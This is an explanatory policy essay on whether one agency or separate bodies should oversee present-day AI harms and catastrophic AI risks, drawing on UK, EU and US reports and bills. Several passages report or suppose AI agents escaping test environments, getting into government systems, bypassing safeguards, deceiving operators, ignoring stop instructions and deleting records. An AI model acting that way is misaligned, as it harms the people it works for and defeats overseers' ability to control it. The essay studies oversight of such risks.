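# Should one agency oversee both present-day AI harms and catastrophic AI risks?

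## The two missions and the bodies that hold them

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers two different jobs. Governments have to deal with the harm AI systems do now, such as when a hiring tool marks down women or an app turns someone's photograph into a fake nude. They also have to keep the most capable systems from causing a disaster, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. The UK founded an institute to study catastrophic risks in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. The UK's equality, data-protection and communications regulators handle most everyday harms. The EU has instead given one office a share of both jobs. Governments now writing AI laws have to choose one of these arrangements or something in between.

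### What the two missions are

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as discrimination, deception of consumers, privacy breaches and abusive images. For example, "nudification" apps make sexual images of real people without their consent. An EU ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026. Victims can complain to an authority or go straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

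Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, through a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or loss of human control. Humans could lose control if a company let a model design and train its own successor without human checks, and the successor then acted in ways that nobody could correct. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs in late 2026 that AI development with little or no human involvement may be close. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his call for an international agreement that humans must always keep control.

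Agencies that oversee present-day harms work largely from complaints. Germany, for instance, has made its Federal Network Agency the central complaints authority under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (Legal 500, *AI In HR*, 2026). With enough complaints, an agency can see which products fail, whom they hurt and how often. It usually acts after the harm has occurred, which Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report on a February 2026 parliamentary hearing, attributes partly to limited resources.

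Overseers of catastrophic risk have no such record of cases, because no AI system has yet caused harm on that scale. They reason instead from tests and from smaller events, of which there have been many. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Overseers have to judge how much such incidents reveal about the odds of a catastrophe. Waiting for a catastrophe and punishing someone afterwards makes little sense if nobody can undo the damage.

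The two missions also concern different companies. A developer builds a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a deployer puts the product to use. Discrimination tends to surface with the deployer, such as an employer that uses software to rank job applicants, and almost any employer, bank or school can be a deployer. British regulators have powers over AI only at this level. Ofcom (communications), the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Catastrophic risk concerns the few developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and an overseer wants to see those models before release.

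That division is loose, though. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the new EU ban makes the developer of an image tool liable if fake nudes are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool's safeguards are inadequate. One person's complaint can therefore lead to a dispute over how a company trained its model.

Most of the work on present-day harms is legal casework. An official collects documents, hears both sides and applies a legal test to what happened. Under draft guidance from the European Commission, whether the software in the hiring example falls in the strictly regulated category depends on how much it influences the decision, and a manager's final signature does not necessarily take it out of that category. Lawyers can settle that question from files and witnesses, but model testing needs engineers. They give a model tasks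 such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, try to get round its safeguards, and estimate what a determined user could do with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that technical staff are the UK institute's most critical asset and that it has to recruit them on salaries below the private sector's.

The two missions also differ in how much the public can see. A discrimination case normally ends in a decision with reasons, which the loser can appeal and other employers can read. Testing an unreleased model involves trade secrets, and a full account of how testers got weapons advice from it would show others how to do the same. Such testing is also close to defence work. A ministerial statement of February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the UK institute's partners. An agency with both missions would need open procedures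 for some of its staff and security clearances for others.

### What a government can hand to an agency

Agencies differ in their powers as much as in the subjects they cover. A government can let an agency test products, make rules, investigate, punish, and promote the industry, in any combination. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, crash-tests cars, publishes the data, and sets national standards.

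The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has all five jobs in some form. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate:

- The office can demand documents from a developer, including technical documentation and summaries of training data.
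- If the documents do not suffice, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code.
- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Systemic risk here means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, though people dispute which risks count. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for withholding information or refusing access is 1% or €7.5 million.

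The office's rule-making is softer, consisting of preparing guidelines and helping to draw up the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Promotion fits least well with the office's other jobs, since it requires officials to help the companies they police. The European Commission's own description, *European AI Office*, lists among the office's tasks advancing policies that "reap the societal and economic benefits" of AI.

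An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced models, usually without power to compel or punish anyone. The UK's institute, AISI, was founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "AISI is not a regulator", the Commons committee wrote, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees new models before release or hears of incidents. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. In the meantime it had no legal right to access, whereas a regulator with a statutory right could at least have tried to enforce it.

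Depending on companies' goodwill may also affect what testers are willing to write. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He was talking about private auditors, but a public institute that depends on the same companies for access is in a similar position, even though they do not pay it.

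Creating "one agency" could mean merging two regulators, or adding a laboratory without regulatory powers to a regulator that issues fines. Under the second arrangement, developers who share secrets with the laboratory may stop doing so, because its new colleagues could use those secrets in a case against them.

### Who holds each mission in December 2026

A combined body is one agency responsible for both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Separate bodies have their own heads and budgets, one for each mission. By that measure the three arrangements look like this:

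| | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National authorities; the AI Office for AI systems within its remit | The AI Office, with power to order changes; the Commission can fine | Mixed |
| UK | At least 13 existing regulators, none of them dedicated to AI | AISI, which tests but cannot compel; no regulator | Separate |
| US | No single federal AI regulator; existing agencies and the states | A testing centre in the Commerce Department; a White House task force; some states | Separate federally, mixed in the states |

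The EU's entry is mixed because the AI Office works on both missions but is not responsible for all of either. A complaint about a hiring tool will normally go to a national authority. In Germany, that is the Federal Network Agency, or the financial regulator BaFin if the AI system is part of a bank's or insurer's regulated services. The AI Office oversees some systems itself. Christoph, writing in May 2026 about the draft Digital Omnibus, an amending law, listed those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office has drafted a template for users of high-risk systems to assess effects on people's fundamental rights, while the Commission is pressing the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents.

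The two halves of the Act take effect at different times, however. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the duties for high-risk systems in hiring and credit start only on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Bans such as the one on nudification apps already apply, but anyone judging the EU's arrangement today can see a good part of its work on catastrophic risks and less of its work on present-day harms.

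In the UK, the split extends to ministerial level. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* records that a July 2026 reorganisation moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Online safety went to the culture department and AI regulation to the business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The February 2025 statement had already said that AISI's work does not centre on deciding what counts as bias, but it also put fraud and child sexual abuse within AISI's remit. Those are present-day harms, so the separation is less clean than the table suggests. The UK also has no regulator for frontier models to merge with another body. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the Commons committee wants one, distinct from AISI.

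The US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force, under former US attorney Jay Clayton, now handles plans for responding to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

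States have begun to fill the gap. New York has launched its own testing programme, and from January 2027 large developers there must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. State attorneys general can also bring ordinary consumer cases, so the states count as mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel proposed giving California the power to shut down a dangerous system, but this is still only a recommendation.

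### Where the positions part

Some people want one agency to be responsible for both missions because the same companies, and often the same models, create both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Others want each mission to have its own agency, head and budget so that neither can take resources from the other. A middle group supports either one agency with protected units, whose staff, money or duties the agency cannot divert, or two agencies that share services such as testing.

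Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact.

1. Does crowding out happen, and to which mission? Crowding out is the loss of staff, money or leadership attention by one mission because the same agency also has another. If it is rare, separate bodies lose much of their appeal. If it is common, a combined body needs protected units at the very least, and its designers have to know which mission to protect.

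2. Can anyone tell the two missions apart in practice? Separate bodies need a rule for who takes which case. The definitions above sort harms by their size and by whether they have already happened, and an AI agent's attack on a government office has victims now while it also warns of worse. If only a few cases are like that, two agencies can pass them back and forth. If many are, the agencies will duplicate each other's work or leave cases to fall between them.

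3. Who looks after a mission that is moved out? A government can narrow an agency's remit in an afternoon, and the work that it drops then needs staff, powers and money somewhere else. Two agencies on an organisation chart may be two working agencies, or one agency and a promise.

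## The case for one body

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of British MPs and peers, asked the government to set up a single AI regulator. The regulator would take complaints about biased or intrusive systems, test risky products before release and order dangerous ones off the market. The committee also wanted a ban on developing AI that could escape human control. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mostly with present-day harms. The wider argument for a combined body starts from the way companies make AI products.

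### Why the two jobs might belong together

The same general-purpose model may rank job applicants for one customer and look for software flaws for another. If it ranks women lower, the cause may lie in the developer's training data, or in the developer's safeguards if it helps a criminal break into a hospital's network. Officials who want either fault corrected have to examine the same model at the same company, so two separate bodies would both have to do that work.

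Two separate agencies may give the same developer conflicting orders. An agency concerned with biological weapons might tell a developer to check the identity of everyone who asks detailed questions about viruses. A privacy regulator might then object to the developer storing those users' passport scans. A combined body could weigh security against privacy before issuing the order, so that the developer would not have to disobey one agency to comply with the other.

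Staff are scarce as well. Witnesses told the Joint Committee that existing regulators may lack the money, expertise and legal powers to deal with AI, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. If each regulator hired its own engineers, the regulators would compete for them with one another, AISI and the developers. A combined body could build one team. That team could test a hiring tool for bias by sending it thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. It could test a model's safeguards by sending thousands of versions of a forbidden request and counting how many get an answer. The first test requires some knowledge of employment law and the second requires knowledge of virology or computer security, but the equipment and statistics are much the same. Two agencies could also share a laboratory, so the shortage of testers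 does not by itself require a merger.

The two missions also need many of the same legal powers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examined AI safety and security, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These included liability and redress, as well as the lack of any legal right of access to models, any compulsory incident reporting or any power to stop a dangerous system. Two months earlier the Joint Committee, starting from human rights, had asked for similar powers. Parliament could write the same power into two statutes at little cost, but using it is more expensive because each agency needs secure premises for confidential material and lawyers who know the companies.

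A single agency that collects reports of all kinds of AI incidents can more easily see how they are connected. Suppose that one company's chatbot leaks a customer's address, another's ignores an instruction to stop, and a third's deletes a client's records. The data-protection regulator might hear about the first incident, and nobody might hear about the other two. If all three chatbots run on the same model, the incidents may have a common cause that matters far beyond customer service. According to Mondaq, the Joint Committee similarly argued that a dedicated body could spot patterns of incidents that indicate a systemic problem and coordinate a response across sectors.

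Companies can also exploit a split between regulators. Computer Weekly reported that Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, had warned about firms "running one regulator against another". A developer could tell the privacy regulator that it keeps users' conversations because the safety agency wants them, and tell the safety agency that privacy law stops it from keeping more. Officials at each agency would hear only half of this and could not easily check it.

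Dividing the work can leave one mission without a law. *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, a transcript of evidence from the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025, includes discussion of a planned bill on "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government could have called such a bill an AI law, but it would not have covered the effects of current systems or helped people with complaints about them.

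People harmed by AI already struggle to find the right office. One of the Joint Committee's examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way may have a data-protection complaint, a discrimination claim and an employment dispute all at once, and may not know that software was involved. Ofcom told the committee that discriminatory content online falls outside its remit unless it is criminal, and its responsibility for AI chatbots is unclear. A single body would give the worker one place to complain, but so would a shared complaints desk, such as the one at Germany's Federal Network Agency.

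Another argument is political and rests more on reasoning than on evidence. An agency that works only on catastrophic risk has little to show for its money in a good year, since success means that nothing happened, and a finance minister looking for savings may cut its budget. If the agency also gets fake nudes taken down and wins compensation for rejected job applicants, it gains the support of grateful members of the public and local MPs. Through these cases, its lawyers also learn how to write a demand for documents that survives a challenge in court, and its managers learn how companies delay. An agency that used its powers for the first time in an emergency would have to learn all this while facing a developer's best lawyers.

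How much of that practice would carry over to catastrophic risks is uncertain. Knowing how to run a fair hearing helps in any case against a company, but even many rulings on hiring software would not teach staff how to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The political argument also assumes that the popular work will support the less visible work rather than crowd it out of the budget.

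### What the Joint Committee found and proposed

The Joint Committee concluded that the law was "patchy and confused", and that many regulators each deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Its inquiry opened in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister.

Many of the gaps it found are in the law. Existing duties fall mainly on deployers, although developers are often better able to find faults and have the bargaining power to exclude their own liability by contract. The Equality Act's rules for businesses that serve the public do not cover dealings between businesses, so they may not apply to the developer of a biased model. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, but private companies do nearly all AI development. Strict liability for defective products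 applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product.

A new agency would fix none of these defects unless Parliament also changed the law, and existing regulators could enforce much of the new law. The committee's evidence therefore supports new duties on developers more strongly than it supports a new regulator. The case for the regulator rests on the gaps between remits, the confusion over complaints and the lack of a body that can examine AI systems across the whole economy before release. At a hearing in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, drew a comparison with the medicines regulator when discussing pre-release examination, Computer Weekly reported. Drug companies need that regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine.

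The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", in the words of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its press release. The proposed powers bear him out. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* and the commentary already cited set them out. An independent body, created by statute, would:

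- serve as the central point of contact for concerns about AI and keep a public record of incidents;
- test AI systems and decide whether high-risk uses may go ahead;
- block a launch, or order a product's withdrawal, if the risk is unacceptable;
- publish binding codes of practice, investigate companies and punish those that break the rules;
- order remedies for individuals without exposing them to prohibitive costs.

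The committee's proposed AI Bill would cover both biased hiring tools and systems beyond human control, ranking them on one scale by the risk they pose to human rights. Low-risk systems would face light duties, high-risk ones would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the riskiest would be illegal. The suggested bans cover subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and improper profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. They also cover developing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, roughly AI that equals or far exceeds people at most mental work, because such systems may be able to evade human control. The public would have a say on the details before the bans became law.

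Human rights can serve as a common measure up to a point. Discrimination breaches the right to equality, and a catastrophe that killed thousands would breach the right to life, so one statute can cover both. But the report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and the approval system reflects those concerns because it applies when someone wants to supply or use a product. A frontier model can already be dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of controls on training and on developers' internal use of their models as a separate gap.

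The proposed ban on very powerful AI applies during development, but it would be much harder to enforce than a ban on emotion inference. An inspector can check whether a product's maker claims it can read a worker's mood. To enforce the ban on very powerful AI, officials would have to judge during training whether a model was about to become too capable, and testers disagree about how to measure that.

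Presumably for that reason, the committee proposed keeping AISI. It wanted Parliament to give the institute a statutory footing and to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing, which they now do voluntarily. The regulator would also test AI systems and could block them, while AISI would examine the most powerful models. Even a leading proposal for a single regulator therefore keeps part of the work on catastrophic risk in a specialised institution. If AISI found that a new model gave usable weapons advice, someone would need the authority to stop its release that day, and the regulator is the natural choice. A bill would have to say how quickly AISI must pass on its results and whether the regulator may overrule its scientists.

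Existing regulators would probably keep much of their work too, since the committee expects the new body to coordinate responses across sectors. They would prefer a coordinating body to a new regulator above them. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. The office has an interest in keeping its remit, but it also knows data-protection law better than anyone else in government. Its answer concerns only privacy, so it has little bearing on the hiring tool whose developer has no equality duty, or on a frontier model that leaks no personal data.

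### The government's response

Before the report appeared, the government had set out its position. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that existing laws and regulators apply to AI and that AISI complements them. This is a defence of separate bodies, although AISI has no power to compel anyone. Pressure for a different approach came from the government's own side. In a Lords debate in June, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer who spoke of "my own Government" asked whether ministers accepted the case for an AI oversight body and would require high-risk AI to be tested before deployment.

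A government spokesperson responded to the report on discrimination, privacy and redress the day it came out by saying that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The institute's work does not centre on any of the report's three subjects. Supporters of a combined body can cite this response as a strong example of how a government can neglect one mission while taking pride in the other.

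The government had two months to reply formally to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*), and *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) gave the deadline as 14 November. It passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International then joined other organisations and experts in writing to the Prime Minister and the AI minister. The government has therefore neither adopted the proposal nor published a detailed case against it.

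Ministers may be undecided. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, said in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that pressure for a single legislative answer was growing, whether the government moved towards one oversight body or kept refining its present approach. But a single law and a single regulator are separate decisions. Many authorities enforce the EU's AI Act, for example.

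### A false choice between present and future

The American law professors Matthew Tokson, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin call the choice between present and future AI risks a false one. People in AI policy debates often treat the two as competing priorities. Some who work on discrimination say that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from people AI already hurts, while some who work on catastrophic risk consider bias minor by comparison.

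The professors are right about legislation. A parliament can pass duties for employers and duties for frontier developers in the same session, and some duties serve both ends. Requiring a developer to document its training data, for example, gives officials evidence for a discrimination case and helps them find out whether a model learned from dangerous biological research. But the argument does not show that one agency should do both jobs. A country could reject the false choice between present-day harms and catastrophic risks by funding two agencies well, just as it could by funding one. The case for a combined body also requires showing that the two missions are cheaper or better done together, which depends on shared testers, powers and information.

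The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued for a central federal regulator. In 2024 it published a model bill for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. "Central" here means that one federal agency, rather than several departments, handles frontier models. Such an agency could do its job without handling complaints about biased hiring. So although the group's case is often cited in support of one AI regulator, someone who wants separate bodies could also accept it and leave bias to the agencies that already deal with discrimination.

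ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a civil-society submission to the Joint Committee's inquiry, goes further toward a combined body. It calls for one framework that covers all AI systems, supported by an independent agency. An agency with authority over every AI system cannot turn away a case for being too small or too speculative, though it could still give the case low priority.

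### Too slow and too easy to capture

Some people oppose any central AI regulator, whatever its remit. They expect it to be slow, because officials consult for months on rules for models that developers replace within the year. They also expect capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator. Developers know more about their models than officials do, hire officials away, and can press for rules so expensive to follow that smaller rivals give up. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, certify frontier developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

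The Joint Committee's proposal partly answers the concern about speed. Parliament would put general principles in the statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which the regulator could revise without a new act. The AI Office has also shown that a public body can start quickly, sending its first formal requests within weeks of the Commission's fining powers taking effect. Sending a request is the easy part, though, and a contested order to withdraw a model could spend years in court. Setting up the body would also take time, and Ludlam and colleagues point out that an AI Act cannot deal with harms that are happening now. But the present arrangement is no quicker. In *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber quotes Sobel as saying that a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving sector means noticing the growing risks late.

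Capture is the more serious worry, and private certification does not remove it. A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. The soft pressure that Rif Saurous described to California senators already arises under private auditing. Government supervision of the certifiers might help, but the supervisors would need the expertise and independence that critics say a central regulator would lack.

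A combined body may be harder for frontier developers to capture than a specialised one. An agency that supervises only frontier models deals with the same few companies every day, and its staff have few other potential employers who need their skills. An agency that also supervises banks, hospitals and employers hears from industries that want developers to bear more of the liability, and from victims with their own lawyers. Those groups have reason to complain if it goes easy on a developer. This protection is weakest for catastrophic risk, where tests are confidential and no victims have yet come forward. If companies did capture a combined body, its work on both present-day harms and catastrophic risks would suffer.

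Ludlam and colleagues also object that one regulator for every sector could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on a hospital and a law firm. The Joint Committee's plan avoids this problem if the existing regulators keep their sectors and the new body concentrates on developers and cases that cross sectors. But a patient harmed by a diagnostic tool would then face two regulators again, one for the hospital and one for the model, and the new body's central contact point would have to make sure that one of them takes the case.

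## The case for separate bodies

Separate bodies appeal to two groups that distrust each other. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, call them "doomers", who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and "ethicists", who work on the harms it already does. Some ethicists call the talk of extinction a trick by technology companies to draw attention away from their current products. Each group has reason to fear for its mission in a single agency, which someone from the other group might run.

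### A small agency for catastrophic risk

People who worry most about catastrophe want a small technical agency whose staff hold security clearances. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires knowledge of such weapons, much of which governments keep secret. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations have neither the clearances nor the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the American AI Security Act, which he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, would review powerful models before release. Checking a lender's software for racial bias requires no clearance, so a combined body would have to bar many of its investigators from some of its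 files.

But security clearances matter for only part of catastrophic risk. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide says weapons tests might need national security expertise, but outside testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. If the aide is right, much of the work on loss of control needs no more secrecy than a bias investigation involving trade secrets.

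A small agency also suits the number of companies involved. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the US think tank the Institute for Security + Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers in the US. Khan suggests that the government could assess them itself, without first building an industry of private auditors. Officials could get to know five companies well, whereas an agency for hiring bias has to deal with almost any employer. But as Khan points out, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how close a model is to improving itself without human help, so even a small agency would have to solve some of the hardest problems in the field.

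A separate agency for catastrophic risks could also respond faster, mainly because its staff could notice an emergency in test results without first dealing with a queue of complaints. Emergency powers themselves do not seem to require a narrow remit. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and the Commerce Department also runs the census and the weather service.

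Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if the testers' findings can't later be used in a discrimination case. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, recommends keeping a US regulator out of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies. The NSA is part of both, which is a difficulty for Gottheimer's bill. But the regulator ControlAI proposes could refuse a developer a licence, which would give the developer a stronger reason to hide a bad result than most discrimination claims would. The need for trust is therefore a reason to separate testers from enforcers, whether they work on present-day harms or catastrophic risks.

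Finally, a specialised agency can stay out of political fights over bias and speech. Arnold and Toner observe that ethicists stress labour, racial and environmental harms, which echo left-wing concerns, while many doomers are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. Bills focused on catastrophic risks have found sponsors in both US parties. A specialised agency also has a legal advantage. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, warns that rules about a model's output could face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A lawsuit over a chatbot's political answers could occupy a combined body's lawyers for years. An agency that tests only for weapons advice, cyberattacks and loss of control would face fewer such suits, though developers could still object to rules on what a model may tell users about viruses.

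### Leaving everyday cases with existing regulators

People who worry most about present-day harms expect a combined body to spend its money on the more dramatic risks and set its enforcement priorities based on press coverage. They would rather leave discrimination, consumer and medical cases with the regulators that already handle them.

Supporters of separate bodies can point to the knowledge of sector regulators. The AI Now Institute argues that the risks of an AI system depend closely on where people use it. A program that summarises text may do little harm in a newsroom, but in a hospital it could leave a patient's allergy out of the notes. A health regulator knows the harm a missing allergy can cause and which hospital procedures should catch it, while a model tester probably does not.

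Existing agencies also have powers they can use on AI. According to AI Now, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has explained how its authority over unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. AI Now examined how far an FDA-style regulator might work for AI and concluded that existing agencies would probably have to transfer some of their projects to it or agree on how to collaborate. A transfer takes time, and victims with open cases would have to wait while officials worked out which agency had their files.

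Taylor Owen, a technology-policy scholar at McGill University, described a similar division to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026. An earlier Canadian bill had proposed one risk-based regulator for many kinds of AI, much as the EU did. Owen doubted that Canada or many other countries were still pursuing that approach, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He expected different bodies to oversee different kinds of AI, and thought that a regulator of online harms could handle most consumer products, using the risk assessments and transparency duties already drawn up for social media. He called emergencies "fundamentally different" and compared them to systemic risks in health care and finance, which have their own authorities. But he did not know what emergency powers Canada had, and he left open who would deal with a catastrophe.

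Separation can also suit AI companies. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan for US regulation, published in June 2026, defines safety as preventing catastrophes. The definition omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on anyone who sells a product. Khan calls this choice defensible but convenient. Ethicists who support separate bodies to protect bias cases may be joined by developers who hope nobody will pursue those cases.

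### What the proposals would create

ControlAI's US plan is the most ambitious. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, since replaced by CAISI, into an independent licensing regulator outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would lead it, and a board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third, and would have to declare each product's purpose and sector to get it.

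Sector regulators would keep their own approval powers. A company that built a diagnostic tool on a licensed model would need an application licence and then the health regulator's approval. ControlAI wants to stop companies from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others. The new regulator would therefore know which sectors used each model, but would not rule on whether a hospital or employer had treated someone unfairly.

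ControlAI suggests that fees from the regulated companies could pay for all this, and cites the FDA as a proven example, but AI Now cites the FDA as a warning. Fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, by one 2022 estimate. Drug companies negotiate how the agency spends the fees and receive regular reports on whether it met its deadlines. A regulator that relied on fees from a handful of frontier developers would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any one of the thousands of companies that pay it.

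In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill on superintelligence in September 2026, the same month that the Joint Committee he chairs called for a single AI regulator. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, would give its powers to the Home Secretary rather than to a new body. The Home Secretary could designate a public authority to enforce the law, with AISI an obvious candidate, but would remain responsible for it. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. The Home Secretary could send in inspectors, suspend work, and issue emergency orders for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no law.

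The bill does not deal with discrimination or consumer cases, so they stay with existing regulators. But it also lets officials use the information they collect only to carry out the Act or to pursue offences under it. An inspector who discovered that a model was leaking medical records apparently could not pass the evidence to the Information Commissioner for a data-protection case. That restriction might reassure developers but leave patients less protected.

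The UK bill to ban superintelligent AI is unlikely to pass. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one, though it is exploring narrower national security measures.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear-weapons laboratories. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request, and anyone who released a system without cooperating would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department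 could not block a model's release because of poor test results. It would report the results and recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A commentary on the bill, *Review* (2025), nevertheless calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation.

The programme's remit is wider than its location suggests. It would study the likelihood of incidents that include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". If a widely used hiring model shut older applicants out of a whole industry, that might count as such an incident. Weapons experts would then have to assess employment practices or find others who could.

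Several proposals from 2026 would require frontier models to go through CAISI, or its parent department, before release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan notes that this rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest.

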